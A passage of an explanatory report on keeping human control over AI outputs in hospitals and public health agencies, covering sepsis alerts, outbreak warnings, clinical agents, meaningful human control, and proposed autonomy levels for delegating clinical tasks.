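# Keeping human control of AI outputs as they become decisions and actions in health and other high-stakes institutions

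## From AI output to institutional decision and action

Hospitals, insurers and public health agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to estimate risks, read scans, draft letters, sort claims and search the news for signs of an outbreak. Some systems only calculate a number, others write text, and newer ones, called agents, carry out several steps in a row, such as telephoning a patient and filing a note of the call. An output usually matters only once someone in the institution, or a rule that someone there approved, turns it into a diagnosis, a prescription, a refusal to pay or a public warning. People keep or lose control during that process, and anyone who later wants to know how a result came about has to retrace it.

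### Outputs, decisions and the people who answer for them

An AI output is what the system produces before anyone acts on it, such as a score, label, draft text or prepared order. A decision is the institution's commitment to a course of action, and an action is the step that changes something in the world, such as giving a drug or denying a claim. Decision authority is the recognised power to determine, approve, stop or reverse a course of action. Attribution means establishing what the AI system and each person contributed to a result. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision, answer for failures and provide a remedy. Legal liability is only one part of accountability. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* lists it alongside professional, ethical, organisational and regulatory responsibilities, which need not fall on the same party.

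A country doctor working alone takes the patient's temperature, decides on treatment, gives the injection and faces the patient afterwards. Institutions divide this work among different people. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, points out that a person may have authority but little information, or expertise without authority, or may have to answer for a process they cannot change. Authority may also be exercised in advance, as when an executive approves a threshold and in effect decides many later cases without seeing any of them.

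Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case in a Nevada emergency department, where a computer flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. Protocol called for intravenous fluids, and the charge nurse told a colleague, Adam Hart, to start them. Hart had noticed a dialysis catheter and refused, because he feared that the woman's failing kidneys could not clear the fluid and that it would end up in her lungs. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The account is Hart's, and the hospital would not comment on the case.

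The flag's authority came from the protocol. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI in three domains, classifies a system as a manager rather than an assistant when the institution expects staff to follow the system's output and justify any departure from it. The Nevada alert was a manager by that test, at least until the doctor stepped in.

### A sepsis score becomes an antibiotic

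The invented case below follows the steps of Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University Hospital. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with seven doctors and eight nurses who worked with the system.

At 14:00 a model reanalyses the record of a 71-year-old woman with a cough and estimates her risk of sepsis at 0.61. The hospital's threshold for high risk is 0.60, so a red card appears on a nurse's tablet. The bedside staff cannot prevent this, because other people set the threshold months ago. The card omits the score and looks the same at 0.61 as at 0.95. Duke's designers knowingly accepted that loss of detail when they replaced a continuous number with coloured categories to reduce the nurses' mental effort.

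At 14:10 a nurse who monitors the whole department from another floor opens the woman's chart. She is the reviewer, the person who checks an output before it takes effect, and she can dismiss the card, wait or call. She does not know why the card is red. Nurses at Duke also could not explain scores when emergency doctors asked about them, and some waited to call until more results had reached the record.

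The nurse calls the doctor at 14:20 and mentions the red card, the cough and a raised lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation. The doctor hears one message and cannot easily tell the model's part from the nurse's. The message may also repeat the doctor's own suspicion. One Duke doctor complained that every order for blood cultures brought a Sepsis Watch call an hour later. If that impression was right, the order had entered the record and raised the score, so the call sounded like a second opinion when it partly reflected the doctor's own. The doctor can still disagree, and the nurse will probably not press the point. In an interview, one Duke nurse described not arguing with doctors, who knew the patient, while the nurse had only a screen. Elish and Watkins found in *Repairing Innovation* that nurses at Duke did much tactful work to get scores across to doctors, and that this work often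 stayed hidden.

The decision comes at 14:35, when the doctor orders an antibiotic. The doctor could instead have asked for more tests, chosen another treatment or done nothing. The order form holds a drug, a dose, a name and a time, and has no field for the score or the call. The pharmacist can still query the dose, and the bedside nurse can hold the drug back because of an allergy, but to both of them it looks like any other doctor's order. At 14:50 the drug enters the vein. From then on, staff can stop the infusion and treat a reaction, but they cannot remove the drug already given.

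Suppose the woman had no infection and reacted badly to the drug. The computer recorded the score 35 minutes before the order, but this is weak evidence that the score influenced the doctor, who may have suspected sepsis anyway. Zhou, Liu and Hua (2026), in *Accountable Action End Points for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health*, distinguish three claims that people often confuse: that an output came before an action, that someone documented its role in the action, and that the action would have been different without it. Only a comparison, such as a randomised trial, can support the third claim. A bad output also does not show who should answer for it. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* recommends that investigators reconstruct the actual chain of events, including what information people had and which controls they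 were allowed to use.

A real deployment shows how hard the separation is even with good data. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) examined a nurse-facing sepsis alert in two emergency departments in San Diego. After its launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without the alert. Nurses answered more than half of the alerts with "Will Notify MD Immediately". The estimated time from arrival to antibiotics for one typical patient was 7.7 hours after that answer and 14.5 hours after "No Infection Suspected". The alert may well have helped, but nurses who chose to notify a doctor were presumably looking at patients who seemed more infected, so the difference in times reflects the alert, the nurse's judgement and the patient's condition together.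 The study did not randomise anyone, and it did not examine the effect on patients who turned out not to have sepsis, like the woman in the example.

Patients whom the model ranks low never enter this chain. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) describes the same effect in hiring, where an AI ranking can exclude candidates without any person seeing them. People still make real choices later, but only among the candidates who remain. The exclusion is less complete in a hospital, where a patient with a low score still has a doctor and a nurse but doesn't get the extra check. One Duke doctor recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch.

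### An outbreak signal becomes a public warning

The second invented case is set in a national health agency, where more people handle the signal and most of them see only what the person before them wrote.

| Step | Who could still stop or change the result | What tends to drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags six news articles about severe pneumonia in a foreign port | The staff who chose its sources and filters; the analyst on duty | Every article that the filters excluded |
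| The analyst checks official sources and writes a note: probably a real cluster, if the local hospital's count is right | The analyst and the team leader | Four of the six articles repeat a single local report |
| A committee reads a summary and advises a warning to travellers | The members, who can ask for more checks or advise against | The condition "if the local hospital's count is right" |
| The agency's director decides to issue the warning | The director | Two members disagreed; software prompted the inquiry |
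| The agency publishes the warning | The agency can correct or withdraw it, but some travellers have already cancelled | The AI's part altogether; readers see the agency's name |

*Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) assesses a chain of roughly this shape at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute. An officer screens articles that a web platform has gathered and filtered, verifies promising signals against official sources and presents them to a daily round table, which makes the final choice of what goes to the health ministry. Over two weeks in July 2023, the institute's selection of 56 sources yielded 1,138 articles, while a wider selection of more than 1,000 sources yielded 35,546. The wider selection detected signals slightly sooner and missed slightly fewer, but no small team could read all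 the articles. Whoever sets the filter therefore decides, before any outbreak is known, which articles nobody will read.

Advising and deciding are also separate roles at the international level. *Alert and response*, from the World Health Organization (WHO), explains that WHO detects and verifies events, assesses their risk and shares its findings through several channels. According to PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas, an emergency committee advises on the gravest events, and the Director-General, not the committee, determines whether an international emergency exists.

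The lost condition in the table's third row is an example of what Hill calls qualification attrition, the weakening of assumptions, uncertainty or dissent as people pass a finding on. In Hill's example, an option that performs best if demand holds and a supplier stays available, with moderate confidence, becomes the option that "analysis identifies" as optimal. Each person may have summarised reasonably, yet the director approved a firmer claim than the evidence supported. A short summary can avoid this by keeping the condition that matters, which even a long report can bury. Hill presents this as a theory still to be tested and says that the process is older than AI, but that AI adds more intermediate summaries, produced faster and looking more finished. That seems right, but measuring how much difference AI makes would require a comparison with conventional committees.

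A label such as "AI-assisted" would restore little of the missing information. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues for describing the AI's role, because correcting grammar is a very different contribution from recommending a decision. Zhou and colleagues propose labels for whether the output initiated, accelerated, modified or supported the action, or had no documented role. In the invented outbreak, the correct label is "initiated", though perhaps nobody in the room knows that by the time the director signs.

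### Agents leave less time to intervene

In both chains, the handovers lose information, but each one is also a pause in which someone can object. Agents remove some of these pauses. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describe a move from one model producing one output to a sequence of models, data sources, tools and human interventions. According to *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, agents with access to hospital software can write to medical records and start clinical tasks. The usual safeguard is to keep recommendation, authorisation and execution separate.

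Suppose that the hospital in the first example replaces the red card with an agent. At 14:00 the agent reads the score, opens the chart, drafts the antibiotic order, checks the recorded allergies, asks the pharmacy to prepare the dose and sends the doctor a message with an approval button. All this takes under a minute. The doctor has exactly the authority that he or she had before. But no nurse has looked at the chart, no conversation has taken place, and the pharmacy is already at work, so that a refusal now means undoing something. If the doctor examines the facts and approves this order for this woman, that is case-specific authorisation. If the hospital has given the agent standing permission to order blood cultures for every patient above the threshold, each order is a delegated action, and a person can only interrupt it or repair the consequences. (How far such permissions should go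 is a matter for the section on setting limits.)

Shortening the time between an output and an action can help patients. Delay harms those with sepsis, and Duke's nurses sometimes waited an hour or two for a busy doctor to come to the telephone. Hill's model lets people exercise authority beforehand by setting objectives, thresholds and permissions, so an executive doesn't have to inspect every output. A hospital that relies on such a standing rule has to monitor the rule and its exceptions. An agent that acts in seconds needs a stopping rule written in advance, so Baydili and colleagues ask for bounded permissions, error recovery and a way to reach a human.

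Scientific American reports that a chatbot is already renewing prescriptions in a Utah pilot, which physician associations oppose. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues interviewed 11 doctors and 14 nurses in Germany for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026). The interviewees mostly spoke about systems they expected rather than ones they used. They were more willing to hand over scheduling and documentation than tasks that required clinical judgement. They also expected to spend the time saved on checking the systems' output, and one nurse said the work "just shifts" rather than going away.

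### What studies of nursing agents have and have not measured

The best recent review of the evidence comes from nursing. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a scoping review from November, searched five databases and included 28 reports. The reviewers selected systems by what they did, regardless of whether they were called "agents". To qualify, a system had to pursue a goal through more than one action, adjust its next step to information it met along the way, and, depending on that information, use an outside tool, change something in its surroundings or hand the case on.

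Thirteen reports met all three criteria, 11 failed at least one, and four were unclear. Of the 13, four concerned robots in trials without nurses or patients, and seven concerned clinical, teaching or patient-information systems outside live care. Only two evaluated nurses and AI working together with real patients.

One of the two was a randomised trial of an outpatient reception service, with 2,164 patients in the analysis. Patients spoke to an audio chatbot, and a nurse stepped in when the software flagged a response as uncertain. Patients were more satisfied with this arrangement than with nurses alone (3.91 against 3.39), and ratings of factual accuracy and safety did not differ significantly. However, the software failed to flag six of the 40 responses that researchers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful, and a nurse relying on its flags would have had no chance to correct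 those six.

The other study covered 1,606 telephone calls that prepared patients for a procedure. A registered nurse reviewed and signed off every encounter, and the software could not give advice on medication. The investigators estimated that each case took 8.9 minutes of nursing time, compared with the 20 minutes nurses reported for usual care, but the study had no concurrent comparison group. Mount Sinai in New York uses an agent named Sofiya for similar calls. The director of its catheterisation laboratory told Scientific American that Sofiya had saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, while a nurse there testified to the city council that nurses must still check its work. Both can be true, and the hours saved on calls show the overall saving only if they account for the time spent checking.

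El Arab and colleagues therefore distinguish between carrying out a task, having decision authority and being accountable. A system carries out a task when it places a call or drafts a note. Whoever can choose, approve or stop a treatment has decision authority. Those who are accountable must explain decisions afterwards, investigate what went wrong, tell the affected patients and put things right. The 28 reports mostly measured tasks, though a few described authority. A nurse or doctor kept that authority in all four patient-facing clinical workflows in the review, including two that did not meet every criterion for agentic behaviour. The reviewers add that a required signature proves only that a checkpoint exists, not that the person signing had the time, information and practical power to refuse.

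None of the 28 reports evaluated accountability or redress after an AI error, though hospitals may well have had arrangements that nobody wrote up. The review covers only journal articles in English up to 10 September 2026, several of the reports share authors or systems, and the reviewers did not formally assess bias. Even so, a wider search would probably not find many such evaluations. El Arab and colleagues worry that nurses could be held responsible for outputs they lack the information or authority to control, but note that no study has yet demonstrated this. The German clinicians already expect to be held responsible in this way. "If something goes wrong, in the end it's still me who is responsible," one doctor said.

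## Conditions for a person to be in control

El Arab and colleagues noted that a required signature proves only that a checkpoint exists. Two accounts describe what else control requires. One, originally about weapons, covers the whole system of people and machines, and the other covers the person who does the checking.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) says that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons, and that it still has no universally accepted definition.

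In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give a philosophical definition of such control that later writers have applied to medicine. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on influences the machine, but lacks the information and options to influence it well. They draw on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an act when it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend these two requirements to people working with machines and call them tracking and tracing.

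Tracking means that the behaviour of the whole system, people and software together, varies with the relevant human reasons and facts. A run of correct answers doesn't establish tracking, because tracking also depends on what the system would have done if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly, but it relied on the snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

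Human control also requires deciding whose reasons count. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) include the patient's reasons alongside the doctor's. They argue that control suffers when the system has no way to take in what patients know about their own condition, such as their pain.

Tracing requires at least one person among those who design, deploy or use the system to meet two demands. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without anyone acting in bad faith. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but feel no responsibility for its use, which they leave to the commanders. The commanders accept responsibility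 but overestimate the weapon. Because neither group meets both demands, there is a responsibility gap. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines this as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

Control in this sense doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, and is culpable for that reason.

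### Four conditions for the person who checks

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) address the narrower question of when a person overseeing a system can reduce its risks, and they name four conditions.

- **Causal power.** The person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that everyone ignores by default.
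- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which step would prevent it. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
- **Self-control.** The person can choose any available course and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it. A worker who slams a stop button by reflex still counts as self-controlled.
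- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risks. An overseer of university admissions who overrides the software to keep out people of colour has the other three conditions and makes matters worse.

Under the definition of moral responsibility that Sterz and colleagues adopt, anyone who meets the first three conditions is responsible for the outcome, so effective oversight consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A hospital that deprives its reviewers of time or information therefore also weakens its grounds for blaming them. All four conditions come in degrees, though, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting.

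Medical writers list similar conditions. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* names knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that the clinician must be able to carry on safely when the system is unavailable. This matters because a doctor whose ward cannot run without the software has little real power to refuse it.

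*Don't blame me* (2026) offers some experimental support for the link with responsibility. Participants oversaw an AI system in a scenario that ended with a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were.

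### Eighty orders in an hour

Suppose a hospital doctor signs 80 orders between six and seven in the evening, spending an average of 45 seconds on each. An AI system has drafted them from patients' records, and they cover blood tests, fluids and repeat prescriptions. The 53rd order restarts a blood thinner for a man who has had an operation. A nurse wrote that afternoon that he had passed blood, but the software reads only medication lists and laboratory results. The doctor approves the order, and the man bleeds heavily overnight.

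The supplier knew the software does not read nursing notes and assumed doctors would read them. The doctor, who knew that her signature counted, believed the software read the whole record. A manager had cut the evening shift from two doctors to one without asking how the software worked.

| Condition | In this case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | The draft would have been the same with or without the bleeding, and nobody downstream corrected it | Fails |
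| Tracing | The supplier knew the limit but left responsibility to doctors; the doctor accepted responsibility but did not know the limit | Fails |
| Causal power | The reject button works for any order, but the doctor cannot slow the queue | Partly met |
| Epistemic access | The note is in the record, but the doctor has no sign that she needs to open it | Fails |
| Self-control | She is tired and working fast, but free to choose | Weakened |
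| Fitting intentions | She wants her patients safe and also has to clear the queue | Met, under strain |

The reject button is a real option, since pressing it would have stopped the 53rd order. The doctor can examine any one order properly, but not all of them, because at five minutes each the queue would take her six hours and 40 minutes.

A reviewer's intentions are under strain because accepting an AI output and overriding it have different consequences. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who examines a thyroid nodule and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means documenting the reasons and reassuring the patient, and it exposes the doctor to liability if the tool turns out to be right. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a duty to report every override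 may also discourage overrides, since reviewers who doubt that they can explain themselves may let an output stand.

An on-screen notice that the software has not read the nursing notes would solve much of the problem. The doctor would then know the software's limit and accept responsibility, so the tracing condition would be met. But she would also have 80 sets of notes to open, and would be as short of time as before.

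Whether she is blameless depends partly on what she did earlier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. They also argue that a pilot should check before take-off whether the cockpit will let him do his duty, and that designers must make this check possible. A senior doctor who helped to choose the software and never asked what information it uses has some of this earlier responsibility. A junior who learned at six o'clock that she was alone has very little, so we must then ask whether the manager or the supplier is responsible.

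### The nearest person takes the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people tend to blame the operator closest to an accident, even one who had little control over it. The title compares the operator of a highly automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

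At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. Operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters where the accident began.

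Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. At the most extreme angle the stall warning stopped, and it sounded again whenever a pilot made the right correction. American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish traces part of this to how regulators certify autopilots. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so any failure after that is attributed to the pilot. A hospital applies the same rule when it calls its ordering software safe because a doctor signs every order.

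The human operator is not always blamed. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault, and that the technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction. Her argument is about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. A few famous accidents also cannot show how often operators are wrongly blamed, and the review of nursing agents described earlier found no study that had demonstrated this among nurses. Still, in the case of the 80 orders, the doctor's name is the only one on the order for the blood thinner, so anyone who investigates will start with her.

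### Oversight that makes a weak system acceptable

Elish's complaint is about fairness to the operator. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues more broadly that the promise of oversight lets institutions adopt systems they should have rejected. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. They typically allow an algorithm to be used in important decisions if a person oversees it, but rarely cite evidence that people can provide this oversight. Most of the studies Green reviewed suggest that people cannot do so reliably (a later section covers measurements of reviewers' performance).

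Part of the difficulty is that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. That problem has grown since Green wrote. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that AI systems alone can outperform people who use those same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks, though such tests cover only part of clinical work. The doctor in the example, however, needed only one fact that the software had not read, and did not have to reason better than it did. Supplying such facts seems a more promising job for a reviewer than repeating the calculation.

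Green's best example of muddled oversight is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling. The court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to show judges a score that may never change a sentence, and the court's assurance that the score does not determine the sentence is empty if the score may change it.

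Oversight also protects the people who chose the system, because they can blame the people who use it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Green concludes that the chief and the suppliers bore more responsibility than the officers, and that no reviewer could have made the system fit for use.

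In a Lancet viewpoint of June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues apply similar reasoning to health care. The viewpoint's summary, which Pakenham-Walsh (2026) reproduces in *Who's really in the loop?*, describes human review as serving "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". Abulibdeh and colleagues give three reasons: AI can amplify existing inequities at great scale, a single supposedly neutral reviewer misses harms to people who face several disadvantages at once, and clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning outputs.

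More time would ease only the last of these. If the ordering software drafted slightly weaker pain relief for older women from one minority group, every order could look reasonable to a careful doctor, because the harm would appear only when someone compared hundreds of them. The viewpoint reports no trial, but this part of its argument would hold even for an ideal reviewer. Abulibdeh and colleagues want AI to be one voice in clinical deliberation, communities to have authority to suspend harmful systems, and liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

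### Placing control in the institution

In reply to such criticism, Sterz and colleagues say that the evidence is mixed. Operators have caught errors in some settings, and where they have not, the four conditions help to show what is missing. Green also wants to keep people involved, but would first require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and show by experiment that the planned oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. Neither side would defend the queue of 80 orders. They differ over the burden of proof, since Green would keep the software out of use until tests had shown that doctors can oversee it.

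Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a person can control an outcome from a distance in time and space. They discuss the proposal that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep control of an autonomous weapon even if nobody approves each attack. They accept the principle but doubt that today's commanders understand such weapons well enough. By the same reasoning, a medical director could control software that places routine orders for blood tests without signing any of the orders, provided that he or she knew what the software reads and had the power to stop it.

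*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* makes developers responsible for defining the intended use, documenting limits and validating updates. Health-care organisations handle procurement, local testing, training, monitoring and incidents, and clinicians interpret the output for each patient. This division is sensible because a doctor can't inspect training data or notice from single cases that a system's accuracy is drifting.

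When responsibility is spread over an institution, it may belong to nobody. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, one legal and policy expert compared relying on the physician to sending a whole football team off the field except the goalkeeper. Participants also described how hard it was to keep the engineers who maintained the systems. When these engineers left, their unwritten knowledge went with them, so a hospital may formally control its software but employ no one who still understands it.

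Individuals can still be named as responsible for shared work. Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023), in *'Team-in-the-loop'*, point out that teams already carry out much clinical oversight in England and Wales. Yet each admitted patient has a named responsible consultant, and each practitioner may remain liable for his or her own field within a joint decision. The consultant answers for the patient's care but has usually had no say in how many drafts per hour the software sends. To control the 80 orders, the institution would also need to name who approved the software knowing that it ignores nursing notes, who set the pace, and who can halt the queue tonight. If it can name only "the department" for any of these, the gap remains. If one director holds all three powers and knows that he or she will answer for their use, the tracing condition is met even though the doctor was badly informed.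 The doctor would still answer for what she could see and change, such as a tenfold overdose clearly visible on the screen.

Even with a well-chosen director, a doctor may be unable to justify a decision to the patient. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio treat this as a separate problem from who is culpable. The director can explain why the hospital bought the software and why one doctor was on duty. But the man who bled will ask the doctor who signed for the drug why he was given it, and the only reason she can give is that the draft looked normal.

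## Setting limits on what the AI may do

A medical director can control ordering software from a distance only by deciding beforehand what it may do. The director has to sort actions into those the AI may prepare for someone to approve, those it may carry out itself and those it may not handle at all. Several proposals from 2026 describe how to do this, but none is supported by evidence from patient care. Utah has been piloting AI prescription renewals since January 2026, though most of the pilot's figures come from the company that runs the service.

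### Five levels, assigned to tasks

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of clinical autonomy. The table adds an invented example for each.

| Level | What the AI system does | Example with a blood pressure drug |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Presents information | Lists the patient's drugs and latest blood tests |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends a course | Suggests renewing the drug |
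| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action and releases it once a person approves it for this patient | Fills in the renewal and waits for the doctor |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within fixed limits without approval in each case | Sends the renewal to the pharmacy if the patient meets written criteria |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts what it does | Adjusts the dose over months as readings arrive |

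Each level applies to a specific task and action within a specific workflow. One product may summarise a chart at A0, suggest a dose at A1 and send appointment reminders at A3. If a hospital gave the whole product a single level, it would have to control the reminders too tightly or the doses too loosely. The workflow matters because the same prepared order is at A2 if a doctor must approve it, but at A3 if it is sent automatically when nobody responds within ten minutes. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) also classifies functions rather than devices. Software that plans the stages of a tooth aligner may be as autonomous as software that guides a drill into bone, but a dentist can revise the aligner plan and cannot undo the drilling.

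The level depends on whether the system can execute the action and whether a person authorises each case. Liu and Liu record separately how strongly an output sways the decision. The level is therefore a poor measure of risk. Duke's sepsis alert would probably sit at A1, although its red card can start a series of steps that ends with an antibiotic. An automatic appointment reminder sits at A3 but could do little harm. A hospital that supervised only systems at A3 and above would overlook the AI advice that most influences its decisions.

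Between A1 and A2, the output becomes something a computer can execute. A doctor who receives a recommendation still has to choose the drug, dose and duration when writing the order, whereas one who receives a prepared order only has to agree. Liu and Liu therefore require explicit, informed authorisation of each case before release. The doctor with the 80 orders explicitly approved each one, but her approval of the blood thinner was hardly informed.

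Utah is trying to write this requirement into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), an article in Azra Bihorac's online publication, describes draft language that the state's AI office posted on 24 November. Under the draft, review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and has authority to change or reject it. The draft rules out five weaker arrangements:

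- spot checks that cover only some outputs
- checks that come once the patient already has the result
- a bare confirmation that the software worked or that the paperwork has no gaps
- a default under which the output takes effect if no clinician objects
- review by a clinician whose workload, time or information does not allow a proper judgement of each output

The last item would rule out the queue of 80 orders. A hospital would still have to work out how many outputs are too many.

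At A3, unlike A2, no one approves individual cases. Someone has approved a rule, and the software applies it to patients whom that person may never hear of. The hospital must then ask whether the rule is right for everyone it covers, including people with unusual combinations of illness. Liu and Liu want two documents before a hospital moves to A3. One records the permissions and the conditions under which they hold. The other, an "autonomy safety case", links the authority to evidence from that particular deployment and states the remaining risks. If a condition fails, such as when the laboratory feed goes down, the hospital should withhold the action or move it to a lower level. Suspending a whole system is a larger step, which belongs with monitoring. Liu and Liu add that a hospital may have good reason to stay at A1 or A2 permanently.

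Utah's draft draws its main line in the same place. It calls a system assistive if it takes no clinical action without a provider's decision, directive if it acts first under an approved protocol, and integrated autonomous if it diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. But hospitals would have to state one class for each tool, which would work badly for a product that both drafts notes and renews prescriptions. Under Liu and Liu's finer scheme, two hospitals might assign different levels to the same task. Liu and Liu ask for independent tests of the scheme's consistency, burden and effects on care, and acknowledge that their examples do not establish that delegated action is safe.

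### Choosing which tasks to delegate

The five levels describe how much authority a system has but not how much it should have. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes setting that limit with an "automation scope of practice", a counterpart to the professional rules on what a nurse or pharmacist may do. The hospital divides a workflow into tasks and assigns each a tier based on its risk, its urgency, how easily someone can verify the output and how much the task depends on knowing the patient. It then checks whether anything calls for stricter review, and finally names who may act on the output and who must supervise.

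Tier 0 covers tasks that a physician must lead, such as final diagnosis, chemotherapy dosing and withholding urgent care, and the AI may supply only information or options. Tier 1 covers drafting notes and summarising results, which a clinician checks before signing. Tier 2 covers analysis, such as possible diagnoses or warnings about drug interactions, and a physician must explicitly accept the output before anyone acts on it. In tier 3, software may carry out scheduling, reminders and the triage of stable referrals on its own, under written rules and with an audit trail. The tier numbers do not match those of the five levels. Tier 0 is closed to automation, whereas an A0 system only informs, and no tier corresponds to A4.

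A task warrants stricter review when the possible harm is severe or irreversible, when the decision is urgent, when there is uncertainty (including disagreement between the AI and the clinician), or when it raises equity concerns. Apart from equity, these criteria can apply to a single patient, so an ordinary drug warning goes to a second reviewer when the patient is unstable or the data are incomplete. A doctor can rarely detect bias from one case, so Pan and colleagues want the hospital to identify in advance the decisions and patient groups for which local tests have found weaker performance, and to start the stricter review automatically in those cases. Clinicians could also request it themselves. A brief check is enough for low-risk, reversible tasks, while the highest-risk tasks require the physician to reason independently and record a justification.

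Urgency is an awkward criterion for limiting what AI may do. Pan and colleagues keep time-critical decisions with physicians, presumably because there would be no time to correct an error. But review also takes time, and delay harms patients with sepsis. It may be safer to let software prepare an urgent treatment early and leave only the final decision to a person than to make the whole task wait for a doctor.

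*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the AI act alone on cases that meet set criteria and support a clinician on the rest. This is attractive where most cases are easy, but it depends on the software recognising the hard ones, which the reception chatbot described earlier did not always do.

The American Medical Association's framework for agents, which Bruce (2026) describes in *AMA*, requires AI to earn clinical authority through evidence. None of these schemes has much evidence behind it yet. Pan and colleagues built their tiers from existing literature, without collecting data or running a formal consensus process. Two of the three researchers also wrote the five-level proposal, so the agreement between the two schemes is not independent support for either.

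### One repeat prescription at three levels

Repeat prescriptions could fit at either end of Pan and colleagues' tiers, which do not include them among the example tasks. Renewing a prescription resembles the routine steps of tier 3, because someone has already chosen the drug and the dose. But each renewal is also a decision to continue treatment, which is close to the treatment selection that tier 0 reserves for physicians.

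Suppose a 58-year-old man asks for another 90 days of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. His last blood test was 14 months ago. His knee is sore, so he has also taken ibuprofen every day for two months, which makes kidney trouble more likely. He buys the ibuprofen at a supermarket, so it is not in his record.

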